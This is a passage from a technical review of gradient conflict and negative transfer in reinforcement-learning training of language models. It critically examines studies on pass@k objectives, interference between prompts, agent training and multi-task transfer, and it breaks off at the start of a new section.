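|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 150 | 550 |
| −0.3 | 370 | 1,700 |
| −0.1 | 2,200 | 13,800 |

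These are minimums because a conflict exactly at the threshold goes undetected half the time. Among 1,000 prompts, finding pairs with a cosine of −0.6 would take at least 550,000 responses, and finding pairs at −0.1 would take nearly 14 million.

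## Does measured conflict accompany lost ability during reinforcement learning?

Two studies tracked conflict and a language model's test performance through the same training runs, and in both, measured conflict worsened as performance fell. Barakat and colleagues compared gradients, while Nguyen and colleagues recorded how training changed the probability of known correct solutions. Neither study shows that conflict between prompts caused the losses.

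### How training for pass@k reweights prompts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Some developers train for it directly, because a system with an automatic checker can try several responses and keep one that passes. For a prompt with success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so its gradient is

∇[1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

The factor in front of ∇p is never negative, so on any single prompt the pass@k gradient points the same way as the pass@1 gradient, and the two objectives can't conflict. They differ in how much weight they give each prompt.

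| Success probability | Weight in pass@8 | Weight in pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.9 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ |

Pass@1 gives every prompt a weight of 1. Pass@8 gives a higher weight only to prompts with a success probability below about 0.26, and almost no weight to prompts that the model usually solves.

### When the two overall gradients conflict

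Let J₁ and J_k be pass@1 and pass@k averaged over all prompts, w(x) the weight of prompt x, and a(x) its agreement score, the inner product of its gradient with ∇J₁. The gradient of J_k is the average of w(x)∇p(x), so

⟨∇J_k, ∇J₁⟩ = E[w(x) a(x)]

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the average agreement score is |∇J₁|². Barakat and colleagues therefore obtain

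⟨∇J_k, ∇J₁⟩ = E[w] |∇J₁|² + cov(w, a)

The first term can't be negative. The overall gradients conflict only if the covariance is negative and larger in size than the first term, which happens when the heavily weighted prompts have gradients that oppose the average. If no prompt has a negative agreement score, training for pass@k can't conflict with pass@1 at any k.

In the two-prompt example, when A starts at 0.5 and B at 0.1, their agreement scores are 0.0245 and −0.0027, and their pass@8 weights are 0.0625 and 3.83. The first term is 0.0212 and the covariance is −0.0256, so the inner product is −0.0044. A step of size 1 along the average pass@8 gradient improves B and makes A worse, which lowers average pass@1 from 0.300 to 0.296 and raises average pass@8 from 0.783 to 0.811. The gradients conflict here for any k of 5 or more, because B's weight must be more than about 9 times A's, and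 that ratio is 1.8^(k−1).

Barakat and colleagues prove a general version of this threshold. Their proof assumes that every prompt with a strongly negative agreement score is harder than every other prompt, which they say may not hold. If the hard prompts agree with the average gradient instead, the covariance is positive, and a small step to increase pass@k also raises pass@1.

### Measurements on very easy and very hard problems

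Barakat and colleagues first checked these conditions on two existing models, without training them. They sampled 32 responses to each of 2,000 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset and took gradients in the final hidden layer only. They then kept the problems that a model almost always or almost never solved.

| | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems kept | 86 (success below 10%) | 29 (success below 5%) |
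| Easy problems kept (success above 85%) | 464 | 627 |
| Average agreement score | +0.0028 | +0.030 |
| Average of weight times agreement score | −0.0011 | −0.27 |

The last row gives the inner product of the pass@k and pass@1 gradients, which is negative for both models. Agreement scores were mostly negative for hard problems and positive for easy ones. On the Llama model, the inner product stayed negative for every combination of difficulty thresholds tested.

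These results depend on very few responses. For the Llama model, the reported weights are about 12 for 38 of the hard problems, 4 for another 21 and 1 for another 27. These weights are consistent with k = 32 and one, two and three correct responses per problem, respectively. The 38 problems with a single correct response carry more than three quarters of the total weight and pass the filter at every threshold, so the different thresholds are not independent tests.

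For the Llama model, the filter also removed about 1,450 of the 2,000 problems, including all those of medium difficulty. Medium-difficulty problems tend to have the largest gradients, so they would contribute heavily to the pass@1 gradient but, at k = 32, hardly at all to the pass@k gradient. A hard problem's gradient might oppose those of the easy problems but agree with those of the medium ones, so including the medium ones could change the sign of the hard problem's agreement score.

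The gradient estimates for the easy problems have a different weakness, which is noise. The formula Barakat and colleagues give for the gradient multiplies each response's log-probability gradient by its raw reward, without subtracting a baseline. If all 32 responses to a problem are correct, subtracting a baseline would make the estimated gradient exactly zero. Without one, the estimate is the average of 32 log-probability gradients, which is pure noise if the true success probability is 1. At a success probability of 0.95, leaving out the baseline makes the noise variance about 20 times as large, assuming correct and incorrect responses have log-probability gradients of similar length.

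In tests of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, the pair of prompts whose gradients had the most negative inner product had a cosine of −0.198, yet the model had solved both prompts on every attempt. Such prompts have almost no room to improve, so their true gradients should be close to zero and the reported conflict is probably noise.

But noise can't explain everything, because only 5.6% of the HumanEval pairs had a negative inner product. Independent noise would make about half of them negative, so the gradients must have something in common. The sampling method may be one reason. Barakat and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, and discarded the least likely ones. Log-probability gradients average to zero only over responses sampled from the distribution being differentiated. If the gradients were computed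 without the temperature and truncation, the gradient of every easy prompt would have a spurious component that makes likely text even likelier. The gradients of easy prompts would then appear to align with one another, while the gradient of a hard problem with an unusual correct solution would appear to conflict with them.

### A training run in which pass@1 fell

A later experiment by Barakat and colleagues avoids the filter and follows a model through training. In each of five runs, they used LoRA to train a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model for pass@8 for 500 steps, with a different random sample of 2,000 training problems. At each checkpoint, they sampled 32 responses to each of 500 held-out problems to calculate pass@1, pass@8 and the cosine between the two overall gradients. The ranges for the cosine are 95% confidence intervals over the five runs.

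| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7007 | 0.8380 | +0.032 ± 0.028 |
| 125 | 0.6979 | 0.8448 | −0.066 ± 0.039 |
| 250 | 0.6919 | 0.8501 | −0.154 ± 0.044 |
| 375 | 0.6846 | 0.8503 | −0.133 ± 0.053 |
| 500 | 0.6767 | 0.8545 | −0.246 ± 0.044 |

Pass@1 fell by 2.4 percentage points while pass@8 rose by 1.65, and both changes were clearly larger than the variation between runs. The timing also fits the theory. Pass@1 fell by 0.28 points in the first quarter of training, when the cosine was near zero, and by 0.60, 0.73 and 0.79 points in the next three quarters.

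Using the same responses for both gradients probably did not cause the negative cosines. The pass@8 weights are never negative, so shared sampling errors push the inner product up, as they do for the agreement score. Noise also shrinks the cosine towards zero. The true cosine at step 500 is therefore probably more negative than −0.246, and the true cosine at step 0 could be slightly negative even though the measured value is slightly positive.

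Estimating the weights from the same 32 responses also does little harm, because when responses come from the model's own distribution, it changes how much each prompt counts but not the expected direction of its gradient. If the researchers again sampled at a lower temperature without correcting for it, the bias described above could still affect the cosine.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that the two objectives conflicted on held-out problems as pass@1 fell, but weaker evidence that the conflict caused the fall. Barakat and colleagues report the cosine but not how large a drop the gradients predict, so the conflict might explain all of the 2.4-point drop or only a small part of it. They also report no comparison run trained for pass@1, which would show whether 500 steps of any similar training lower pass@1 on these problems.

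Neglect could produce the same decline without any conflict. At a success probability of 0.95, a prompt's pass@8 weight is about six billionths, so training does almost nothing to maintain that success rate. Noisy updates move the parameters in partly random directions, and a success rate that high has much more room to fall than to rise. To distinguish neglect from conflict, a researcher could take the inner product of each held-out prompt's gradient with the actual change in parameters, and check whether success rates fell most on the prompts with the most negative values.

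Pass@k training can lower pass@1 without raising pass@k. In *POPE*'s experiments on problems that the starting model almost never solved, raising k lowered both the average reward and the share of problems solved in eight attempts. Giving a prompt a large weight doesn't help when none of its sampled responses is correct. According to *POPE*, even when a correct response occurs, training for pass@k narrows the reward gap between correct and incorrect responses, which slows learning.

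### Measuring interference without gradients

Nguyen and colleagues take a fixed set of correct solutions and calculate how each update changes their log-probability. For a solution y′ to prompt x′, the change at step t is

Δ_t(x′, y′) = log π_{t+1}(y′ | x′) − log π_t(y′ | x′)

They average this over many prompts and correct solutions sampled from a reference model, usually the base model (the model before training). They call a negative average "negative interference". A second measure averages the squared change over both correct and incorrect responses to show how strongly an update affects other prompts in either direction.

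The first-order rule for single responses predicts each change from an inner product of gradients. Measuring the change directly takes much less compute, because it only requires running the model on stored text before and after the update. The direct measurement also includes everything that an inner product of raw gradients leaves out, such as Adam's rescaling, the other prompts in the batch and the curvature of the objective. However, it measures the effect of a real update on particular solutions instead of on the success probability.

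The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 3 billion, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The fixed set contained four base-model responses to each training problem. Training ran for 500 steps with 64 problems per batch, so it covered 32,000 problems, less than one pass through the data. Most of the change in a solution's probability must therefore come from updates on other problems.

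On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average change in the log-probability of correct solutions became more negative during training, and the squared changes grew. Average pass@1 rose steadily, but pass@256 fell below the base model's level after about 300 steps. The table shows the percentage scores of each base model and its trained version on two of the four test sets.

| Model | Minerva pass@1 | Minerva pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
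|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.8 → 24.0 | 70.7 → 65.1 | 58.8 → 72.7 | 95.6 → 95.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 11.6 → 29.4 | 66.9 → 60.7 | 59.7 → 80.4 | 96.0 → 92.8 |
| Llama 3B | 8.3 → 15.8 | 49.3 → 50.7 | 26.6 → 54.1 | 91.4 → 88.2 |

To connect the two trends, Nguyen and colleagues picked pairs of checkpoints from a training run. For each pair, they sampled correct solutions to the test problems from the earlier checkpoint, measured how much less probable those solutions were at the later one, and compared this with the change in pass@128. They report a "strong correlation" on all four test sets but give no coefficient in the text.

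Such a correlation would be likely even if neither quantity affected the other. Both drift in one direction during training, so checkpoints further apart tend to differ more on both. The number of steps between checkpoints might predict the fall in pass@128 just as well. The pairs also overlap, since ten checkpoints give 45 pairs but only nine separate stretches of training. Comparing problems within one stretch would be a stronger test. If interference is responsible, the problems whose solutions lost the most probability should be the ones the model stops solving.

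### Lost ability or a change of style?

An old solution can become less probable because the model has lost the ability to solve the problem, or because it now solves it in another way. The two effects can be separated exactly. Suppose the success probability on a prompt changes from p to p′. The probability of a particular correct solution is the success probability times the share of correct responses that are that solution. Taking logarithms and averaging over correct solutions from the old model gives

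average change in log-probability = log(p′/p) − D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions of correct solutions. It is zero if the model's correct solutions keep the same relative frequencies and positive otherwise. The average can therefore fall even when the model gets better at the problem.

For example, suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and half of its correct solutions use code and half use prose. After training, it solves the problem 90% of the time but uses code in only 1% of its correct solutions. The first term is log(0.9/0.5), or +0.59, and D is 1.61. The average log-probability of the old correct solutions therefore falls by about 1.03, even though the model now solves the problem much more often.

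This is close to what happened in the experiments. Nguyen and colleagues found that the Qwen models used both code and prose at first, but almost entirely prose by the end of training. Their reward could also change the style of responses. It gives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required box and −1 for a wrong response without the box, so the model learns to format answers even on problems it can't solve.

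A change of style can itself reduce ability. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, code was initially more accurate than prose, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute the fall in pass@256 to the model no longer writing code. On the other three test sets, prose was more accurate from the start. Pass@1 rose even on Minerva, so the loss was on problems that the model had solved only occasionally. Instructing the trained model to write code would show whether it had lost the ability or just stopped using it.

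The fall in pass@256 is better evidence of lost ability than the fall in log-probability, because any correct solution counts, whatever its style. But pass@256 is sensitive to changes that a user sampling one response would hardly notice. If a model's success probability on a problem drops from 2% to 0.2%, pass@128 drops from about 92% to 23%, while pass@1 drops by less than two points.

### Which problems gain and which lose

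Nguyen and colleagues call the overall pattern winner-take-all, a term from the earlier work on ray interference. They compared the test problems on which accuracy rose most with those on which it fell most. The base model already gave relatively high probability to correct solutions of the first group and low probability to those of the second, so training seems to have widened an existing gap.

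Part of the pattern may come from how the problems were chosen. Accuracy is measured from a limited number of responses, so accuracy on a hard problem that the base model solved by luck will seem to fall even if the model's ability hasn't changed. Choosing the problems with one set of responses and measuring accuracy with another would remove this effect.

They attribute the pattern to how policy gradients weight responses. Training seldom reinforces a response that the model rarely samples. They illustrate this with a toy learner that has 50 possible actions, two of them correct. Policy-gradient training concentrated on whichever correct action was already more probable, while supervised training on both evened out their probabilities. Because the toy learner has only one prompt, the example shows that a model can narrow its range of solutions without conflict between prompts, but conflict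 is needed to explain why training on one problem makes the model worse at another.

To reduce the losses, Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model failed when it always chose the most probable token. They also added a penalty for making the base model's responses less probable. On Minerva, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a pass@256 of 71.7% with this method, compared with 60.7% with GRPO, and its pass@1 was slightly higher. The measured interference also shrank, but the penalty acts directly on the quantity being measured, so the improvement doesn't show that removing easy problems protected the hard ones.

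*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) gives a rival explanation for falling pass@k. When a model rarely solves a problem, most groups of responses contain no correct one and give GRPO no signal. Meanwhile, other updates make the model's responses less varied, so the model may lose the rare correct solution before training samples and reinforces it.

Zhou trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO three times and tested it on 3,000 held-out problems. Losses in problem-solving ability were concentrated on what the paper calls boundary problems, which the base model solved less than 10% of the time but had more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. On average, 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved within 256 attempts went unsolved after training. Some of these losses are due to chance, since a model with a 0.4% chance of solving a problem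 on each attempt can solve it in one set of 256 attempts and will still fail throughout the next set about 36% of the time. The count is also hard to reconcile with another table in the paper, which gives an average of only 201 lost problems across all levels of difficulty.

The model never trained on these held-out test problems, so a shortage of correct samples can't have affected its performance on them directly. Any real loss must have come from training on other problems, which changed the shared parameters. Zhou acknowledges that the mathematical model leaves out this coupling between prompts.

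The control experiments suggest which training problems caused the loss of ability, although most were run only once. The pass@256 changes in the table are for boundary problems, in percentage points relative to the base model.

| Training method | Overall pass@1 | Change in pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1,000 steps | 25.0% | −39 |
| GRPO, stopped at step 300 | 25.0% | −16 |
| GRPO without the riskiest problems | 26.7% | −12 |
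| Penalty for leaving the base model on the riskiest problems | 28.8% | +2 |

The riskiest problems were those that the base model failed in all eight attempts. Leaving them out prevented most of the loss of ability, which suggests that training on hard problems was the main source of the damage. Nguyen and colleagues improved coverage by leaving out the easy problems instead, though they also added a penalty. Both changes reduce training on part of the data, and stopping training early also helped. The interventions therefore give conflicting evidence about which prompts harm which.

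*POPE* makes a cleaner comparison because one of its runs contains no easy problems. Adding 256 easier problems to 256 hard ones sped up early progress on the hard problems, but pass@32 then levelled off lower than it did when training on the hard problems alone. In a smaller experiment with one hard problem and one easy one, an unrelated easy problem greatly delayed solving the hard problem, while a related one did much less harm. The two easy problems had similar success rates at the start, so difficulty doesn't explain the difference. But *POPE* judged relatedness by how similar the problems' text was and reports no gradients, so it is unknown whether the unrelated pair's gradients conflicted.

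### Interference between similar prompts in agent training

A language-model agent receives a new prompt at every step, containing the task, its recent actions and its current observation. Successive prompts are nearly identical, but the right action may change. *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this similarity explains why agents keep making some mistakes, such as repeating a useless action, after reinforcement learning should have removed them.

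They tested for interference directly in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They took one gradient step on a single prompt and action, then measured how the probability of an action changed on another prompt. The effect was strongest when the two actions were the same. Reinforcing an action on a prompt where it is right can therefore make it more likely on a prompt where it is wrong. In this case, the gradients of the two responses are similar, but the gradients of success on the two prompts conflict. The gradients of success also conflict for the pair of near-identical prompts with opposite answers that Barakat and colleagues constructed.

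Liu and colleagues also explain why such a mistake might persist. Suppose an agent takes a bad action with probability q, and the action raises the risk of failing the task by r. The agent's success rate when it takes the action is r(1 − q) below its average, so the action's expected advantage, weighted by how often it occurs, is −qr(1 − q). This negative advantage corrects the mistake most strongly at q = 0.5, and the correction weakens as q approaches 1. If r is 0.2, the correction is 0.05 at q = 0.5 but less than 0.01 at q = 0.95. A constant push of 0.02 toward the action from similar prompts would be weaker than the correction at q = 0.5 but stronger at any q above about 0.89.

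The one-step test shows that similar prompts interfere with each other, but the argument assumes how large this effect is during real training. The proposed remedy is to also train the agent to judge whether actions are good or bad, so that it represents the two kinds differently. On unfamiliar kinds of ALFWorld task, this raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 81.5%. The model's internal representations of good and bad actions also moved further apart. However, the method uses judgements from a larger model and adds advice about common mistakes to the agent's prompts, and either could improve performance without reducing interference.

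## How well does gradient conflict predict negative transfer?

In most studies that compare the two, gradient conflict predicts negative transfer poorly. Some recent studies report strong correlations, but their samples are small or selected. Almost all of this research concerns whole tasks, such as recognising paintings or answering science questions, so it applies to single prompts only indirectly.

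### What a fair test needs

To test whether gradient conflict predicts negative transfer, a researcher has to measure it before joint training. During joint training, a model that has already failed at a task produces different gradients from one that has learned it, so a low cosine similarity could be a consequence of the failure.

The test also needs a comparison run without the suspect prompts. The remaining prompts should get the same number of updates in both runs, because otherwise the comparison also measures the effect of longer training. A third run that replaces the suspect prompts with ones whose cosines are near zero would show whether adding prompts that don't conflict does just as much harm.

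A measure of gradient conflict has to predict negative transfer on data that wasn't used to choose the measure. A researcher who calculates cosines from different layers and checkpoints and tries several thresholds will probably find a combination that fits the known results by luck.

Both quantities in such a test are noisy, so their measured correlation would be below 1 even if the underlying relationship were perfect. GradAlign's scores had a correlation of 0.49 between repeated measurements with 128 responses per problem. If the measured losses had a correlation of 0.5 between repeated training runs, the expected correlation between scores and losses would be at most √(0.49 × 0.5), or about 0.49.

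Testing single prompts is harder still. If a prompt's success rate is near 50% and each run samples 1,000 responses, the difference in that rate between two runs has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Leaving one prompt out of thousands would rarely change another prompt's success rate by that much, so researchers would have to leave out whole groups of prompts.

### Early results on whole tasks

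In *ForkMerge*, Jiang and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects in images of several styles, with either paintings or quick drawings as the target task and all the other styles as the auxiliary task. Starting each trial from the same parameters, midway through training, they compared the network's performance on validation images after one step on both tasks with its performance after one step on the target task alone. The difference was only weakly related to the cosine between the two tasks' gradients, and the harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely.

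This test measures conflict beforehand and includes a comparison without the auxiliary data. But it covers only one step, so it is weak evidence about the result of a whole training run.

*Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* compared whole training runs of T5, a language model, on two collections of language tasks. Some models had a separate output layer for each task, while others used one decoder for all tasks. The average cosine between task gradients was similar in both designs, and the paper reports that transfer was too. But the single-task averages in its results table don't match the scores they summarise. Recomputed from the nine listed scores, the average for GLUE, one of the collections, falls by 0.9 points under joint training with separate output layers and rises by 1.0 with the shared decoder, despite the similar conflict.

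Another comparison in the paper used models trained without the text that tells them which task to perform. Towards the end of training, these models had slightly less conflict than models trained with the text, but they scored lower on every task. The paper concludes that conflict is "rarely predictive of negative transfer", particularly when measured by differences in gradient length. The paper covers only a few model designs, and an average over all tasks can't show which task's performance will get worse.

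In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, into 20 classification tasks. They trained each of three target tasks alongside different, randomly chosen sets of the others, and measured the cosine between the target's gradient and the summed gradient of all tasks throughout training. A lower cosine was associated with worse optimisation, including a loss that curved more sharply around the solution. But the cosine had almost no correlation with accuracy on test images. For the task of recognising fish, the set with the lowest cosine gave the best accuracy.

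The measure itself may be part of the explanation. If K gradients are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between one of them and their sum is 1/√K. This cosine falls from 0.71 with two tasks to 0.22 with 20, even though no gradients conflict. A low cosine in this experiment could therefore mean that the model trained on more tasks and more images, which may have helped it.

### Later results from language models

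Zhu, Jin and colleagues (*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code, and tested each trained model on all four. They did the four runs once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO, and for each method compared the total parameter changes from the four runs.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine between two tasks' updates | 0.1 to 1 in size | about 0.00001 |
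| Average length of an update | 7.4 | 0.03 |
| Average change in accuracy on other tasks | −5.1 points | +2.3 points |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that supervised updates overlap and interfere, while reinforcement-learning (GRPO) updates are nearly orthogonal and can coexist. But the supervised updates had about 250 times the norm, so they would probably have done more damage whatever their direction. Sampling noise would also push the cosines between GRPO updates towards zero.

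For particular pairs of tasks, changes in accuracy don't follow the cosines between updates. Zhu and colleagues cite mathematics and code as tasks whose supervised updates point in opposite directions, yet training on either lowered accuracy on the other by only about 2.5 points. Training on science lowered accuracy on logic by 21 points, while training on logic raised accuracy on science by about one. The cosine between the two updates could not have predicted both results, because it has the same value whichever task is trained on.

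The cosine between two updates also differs from the quantity in the first-order rule. The rule would compare the science update with the gradient of performance on logic, but the cosine uses the direction that a separate logic run eventually took, which doesn't give that gradient.

Zhu and colleagues then added together the updates from separate GRPO runs, without further training. They report that the combined model kept about 95% of the single-task models' accuracy, compared with about 66% for supervised fine-tuning. But most of that accuracy was there before training. The combined model kept 6.6 of the 9.3 points that single-task training had added to average accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters, and 3.3 of the 6.5 points added at 7 billion, so nearly orthogonal updates still interfered when combined.

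Negative transfer without measured gradient conflict also occurs outside language models. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) reports negative transfer when a model learned to predict both the hardness and the electrical resistivity of alloys. The cosine between the two tasks' gradients was −0.0002, with a spread of 0.028. This is indistinguishable from zero, although the paper calls it "slightly negative". Hardness predictions got worse as the resistivity data grew from 5,000 to 25,000 samples, so data imbalance is a more likely cause than gradient conflict.

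Better evidence supports using cosines for ranking. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used them to decide which of six domains to train on next. The method favours domains that the model is currently learning from and whose gradients agree with those of the other domains. It calculates the cosines from the last four layers and updates them every two steps. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 33.9%, compared with 32.1% for a version that ignored the cosines and 31.8% for random sampling. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the corresponding figures were 31.3%, 28.5% and 29.2%.

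Low or negative cosines did not reliably mean harm, though. The gradients for mathematics and code agreed weakly with those of every other domain, and often conflicted with them. Training on mathematics alone still improved accuracy on predicting the behaviour of programs by 5.0 points. Mathematics ranked low, as the cosines suggested, while training on questions about tables improved accuracy by 14.6 points. Some of the gain from mathematics may have come from learning to present answers in the expected form, which training on any domain could teach.

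Yang and colleagues' method also sampled mathematics and code less often than random sampling did, yet scores on most tests of those domains rose slightly. Yang and colleagues attribute this to general skills learned from the other domains, which the cosines don't capture.

### Larger gradients, but not larger gains

Under the first-order rule, a small step along a task's gradient g improves that task by η|g|², so we might expect tasks with the largest gradients to improve fastest.

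Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found that tasks with larger gradients did not necessarily improve more. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO on several tasks at once, sampling each task equally often. On the 7-billion-parameter model, programming problems had squared gradient lengths up to 15 times those of competition-style mathematics, but some of the smallest gains in reward. In a separate set of mathematics tasks, basic arithmetic had squared gradient lengths up to 33 times those of the others, but improved least in the second half of training. Within a single task, larger gradients did tend to coincide with more progress.

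Wu and colleagues also tried sampling tasks more often when their gradients were larger. This lowered average accuracy in five of six comparisons, at worst from 69.7% to 66.0%. They found no explanation in rewards, advantages or response lengths. One possible explanation is that sampling noise made some tasks' gradients look larger than they were.

The study measures gains during joint training and has no single-task runs for comparison, so it doesn't measure negative transfer. But it shows a weakness in using raw inner products to compare pairs of tasks. A task with unusually large gradients will seem to have the strongest effects, good and bad, on every other task.

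### A strong correlation among six robots

Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, report a correlation of 0.815 between gradient cosine and transfer. They trained one network to control 16 simulated walking robots, using recorded attempts, 70% of them from the early, unskilled phase of learning. They measured transfer as the difference between each robot's return (its total reward) under this shared training and its return from training on that robot alone. For gradient cosine, they averaged the cosines between that robot's gradient and those of the other robots.

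The correlation covers only the six robots, out of 16, whose return changed by more than 10. The table shows those six and, below them, four of the other ten.

| Robot | Average cosine | Trained alone | Trained jointly | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | 0.102 | 13.8 | 52.4 | +38.6 |
| Unitree Go1 | 0.118 | 14.5 | 40.1 | +25.6 |
| Badger | 0.118 | 16.0 | 40.5 | +24.6 |
| Unitree A1 | 0.114 | 14.6 | 27.4 | +12.8 |
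| Unitree H1 | 0.097 | 54.5 | 6.0 | −48.5 |
| Unitree G1 | 0.088 | 78.9 | 0.9 | −78.1 |
| Barkour VB | 0.128 | 55.1 | 55.0 | −0.1 |
| Bittle | 0.080 | 45.7 | 44.9 | −0.8 |
| Cassie | 0.074 | 1.2 | 1.6 | +0.5 |
| Anymal B | 0.070 | 48.0 | 47.8 | −0.2 |

Over all 16 robots, the correlation in Abe and colleagues' figures is only about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.26 to 0.68. Selecting robots by how much their return changed excludes those for which the cosine predicted a loss or gain that didn't happen. G1 lost almost its entire return, but none of the five robots with lower average cosines lost as much as one point. Barkour VB had the highest cosine and gained nothing.

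Even among the six selected robots, something other than gradients could explain the pattern. The four that gained all walk on four legs, like most of the robots in the data, while the two that lost walk on two. All 16 average cosines were positive, so no robot's gradient conflicted with the others' on average. The gradients also come from the joint training run itself, so the test doesn't meet the requirement to measure conflict beforehand.

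Abe and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by grouping the robots by body shape and updating the network on one group at a time. On the forward-walking data, this raised the average return from 37.6 to 52.0. Nearly half of the improvement came from making more updates, since ordinary training with the same number of updates reached 44.2. Across the two datasets dominated by unskilled attempts, grouping improved the return by 34%, compared with about 7% for PCGrad, which removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes another's. PCGrad's smaller gain suggests that conflicting gradient directions were not the main problem.

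### A strong correlation among toxicity tests

The best correlation without this kind of selection comes from chemistry. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, used Tox21, a dataset with the results of 12 laboratory toxicity tests on the same molecules. They trained a model to predict each test's results, then another for each of the 66 pairs of tests. Across the pairs, the correlation between gradient cosine and the benefit of joint training was 0.71.

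Pairs with a gradient cosine similarity above 0.05 gained 2.3 percentage points on average, and 78% of them benefited. Pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8 points on average, although 31% still benefited. Pairs with nearly orthogonal gradients were more likely to lose than to gain, so the useful threshold was slightly above zero.

A correlation of 0.71 accounts for about half of the variation in benefit. It rests on only 12 tests, each of which appears in 11 pairs, so the 66 pairs provide much less evidence than 66 independent pairs would. The benefit is an average over the two tests in a pair, which could hide a loss on one of them. Zhang and Cheng's standard procedure averages the cosines over the last fifth of training, and they didn't check their thresholds on a different set of tests. The correlation is still more direct evidence for prediction than the robot result, because it includes every pair.

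### Do prompts need to have samples in common?

Zhang and Cheng argue that gradient comparisons work only if the tasks share training examples. They reduced the proportion of molecules shared by two tests and checked how well the gradient cosines matched the relationship between the tests' results.

| Molecules in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.25 |
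| 10% | 0.15 |

Unlike the 0.71 result, this experiment tests whether cosines reveal which toxicity tests tend to give the same answer, not whether joint training helps. The true relationship between two tests' results also becomes harder to calculate as fewer molecules undergo both. Zhang and Cheng attribute about half of the decline to this problem but acknowledge that they can't fully separate it from a failure of the gradients.

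They also state as a theorem that gradients from entirely separate examples carry no information about how two tasks are related. Prompts are separate examples by definition, so if the theorem held for them, comparing their gradients would be pointless. But the proof sketch relies on the two gradients being independent once the model's parameters are fixed. This independence applies only to their sampling errors, so the average gradients can still agree or conflict.

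Suppose a researcher splits a set of molecules at random and trains a model to predict the results of the same toxicity test on each half. The halves share no molecules, but their gradients estimate the same average gradient and will tend to agree. If the researcher reverses every label in one half, the gradients will tend to oppose each other. Mueller and colleagues similarly split a set of clothing pictures into two halves and found that training on both improved accuracy on the first.

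The first-order rule doesn't require shared examples either, since it applies to any two prompts, however different their texts. Comparing prompts can't separate the effect of different wording from the effect of different correct answers, but predicting harm doesn't require separating them. The overlap experiment shows that comparisons between different inputs are noisier, so prompts need more careful measurement than tests on the same molecules.

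### What carries over to single prompts

A task's gradient averages over many examples, so it has much less noise than a single prompt's gradient. Negative transfer should therefore be easier to predict between tasks than between prompts. Studies of tasks have still had mixed results, which is a reason to be cautious about predictions based on cosines between individual prompts.

Averaging gradients over each task can make negative transfer harder to predict. Two tasks can have orthogonal average gradients even if many of their prompts conflict, because conflict in some pairs cancels agreement in others. A low correlation between gradient conflict and negative transfer across tasks therefore doesn't rule out accurate predictions for particular prompts. The studies of pass@k and of changes in log-probability don't settle whether such predictions are accurate either. They measured conflict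 and lost performance together, but didn't compare runs with and without the suspect prompts.

Noise isn't the only obstacle. Prediction can fail even if a researcher knows every gradient exactly.

### Steps long enough for curvature to matter

Curvature can reverse the first-order prediction. Suppose a step of length s along A's gradient changes B's loss by

−s + 5s²

The gradients agree, so a small enough step lowers B's loss. A step of 0.1 lowers it by 0.05, but a step of 0.3 raises it by 0.15. Any step longer than 0.2 harms B, although the cosine predicts a benefit.

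Curvature could help explain why Jiang and colleagues sometimes found more harm when gradients agreed. In the example, suppose B's own step has the ideal length of 0.1. Adding an identical gradient from A doubles the step to 0.2, which leaves B's loss unchanged. Adding an exactly opposite gradient cancels the step, so the loss is again unchanged. Full agreement and full conflict therefore do the same damage compared with training on B alone. Reducing the learning rate would remove the harm from agreement but not from conflict.

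Curvature also lets orthogonal updates interfere. If the loss contains the term 4θ₁θ₂ and both parameters start at zero, increasing either one alone by 0.1 leaves the term at zero, but increasing both by 0.1 raises it to 0.04. Two training runs could each make one of these changes safely, but adding their updates would still do harm. This may partly explain why Zhu and colleagues' combined models lost some of their gains.

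### Gradients that turn during training

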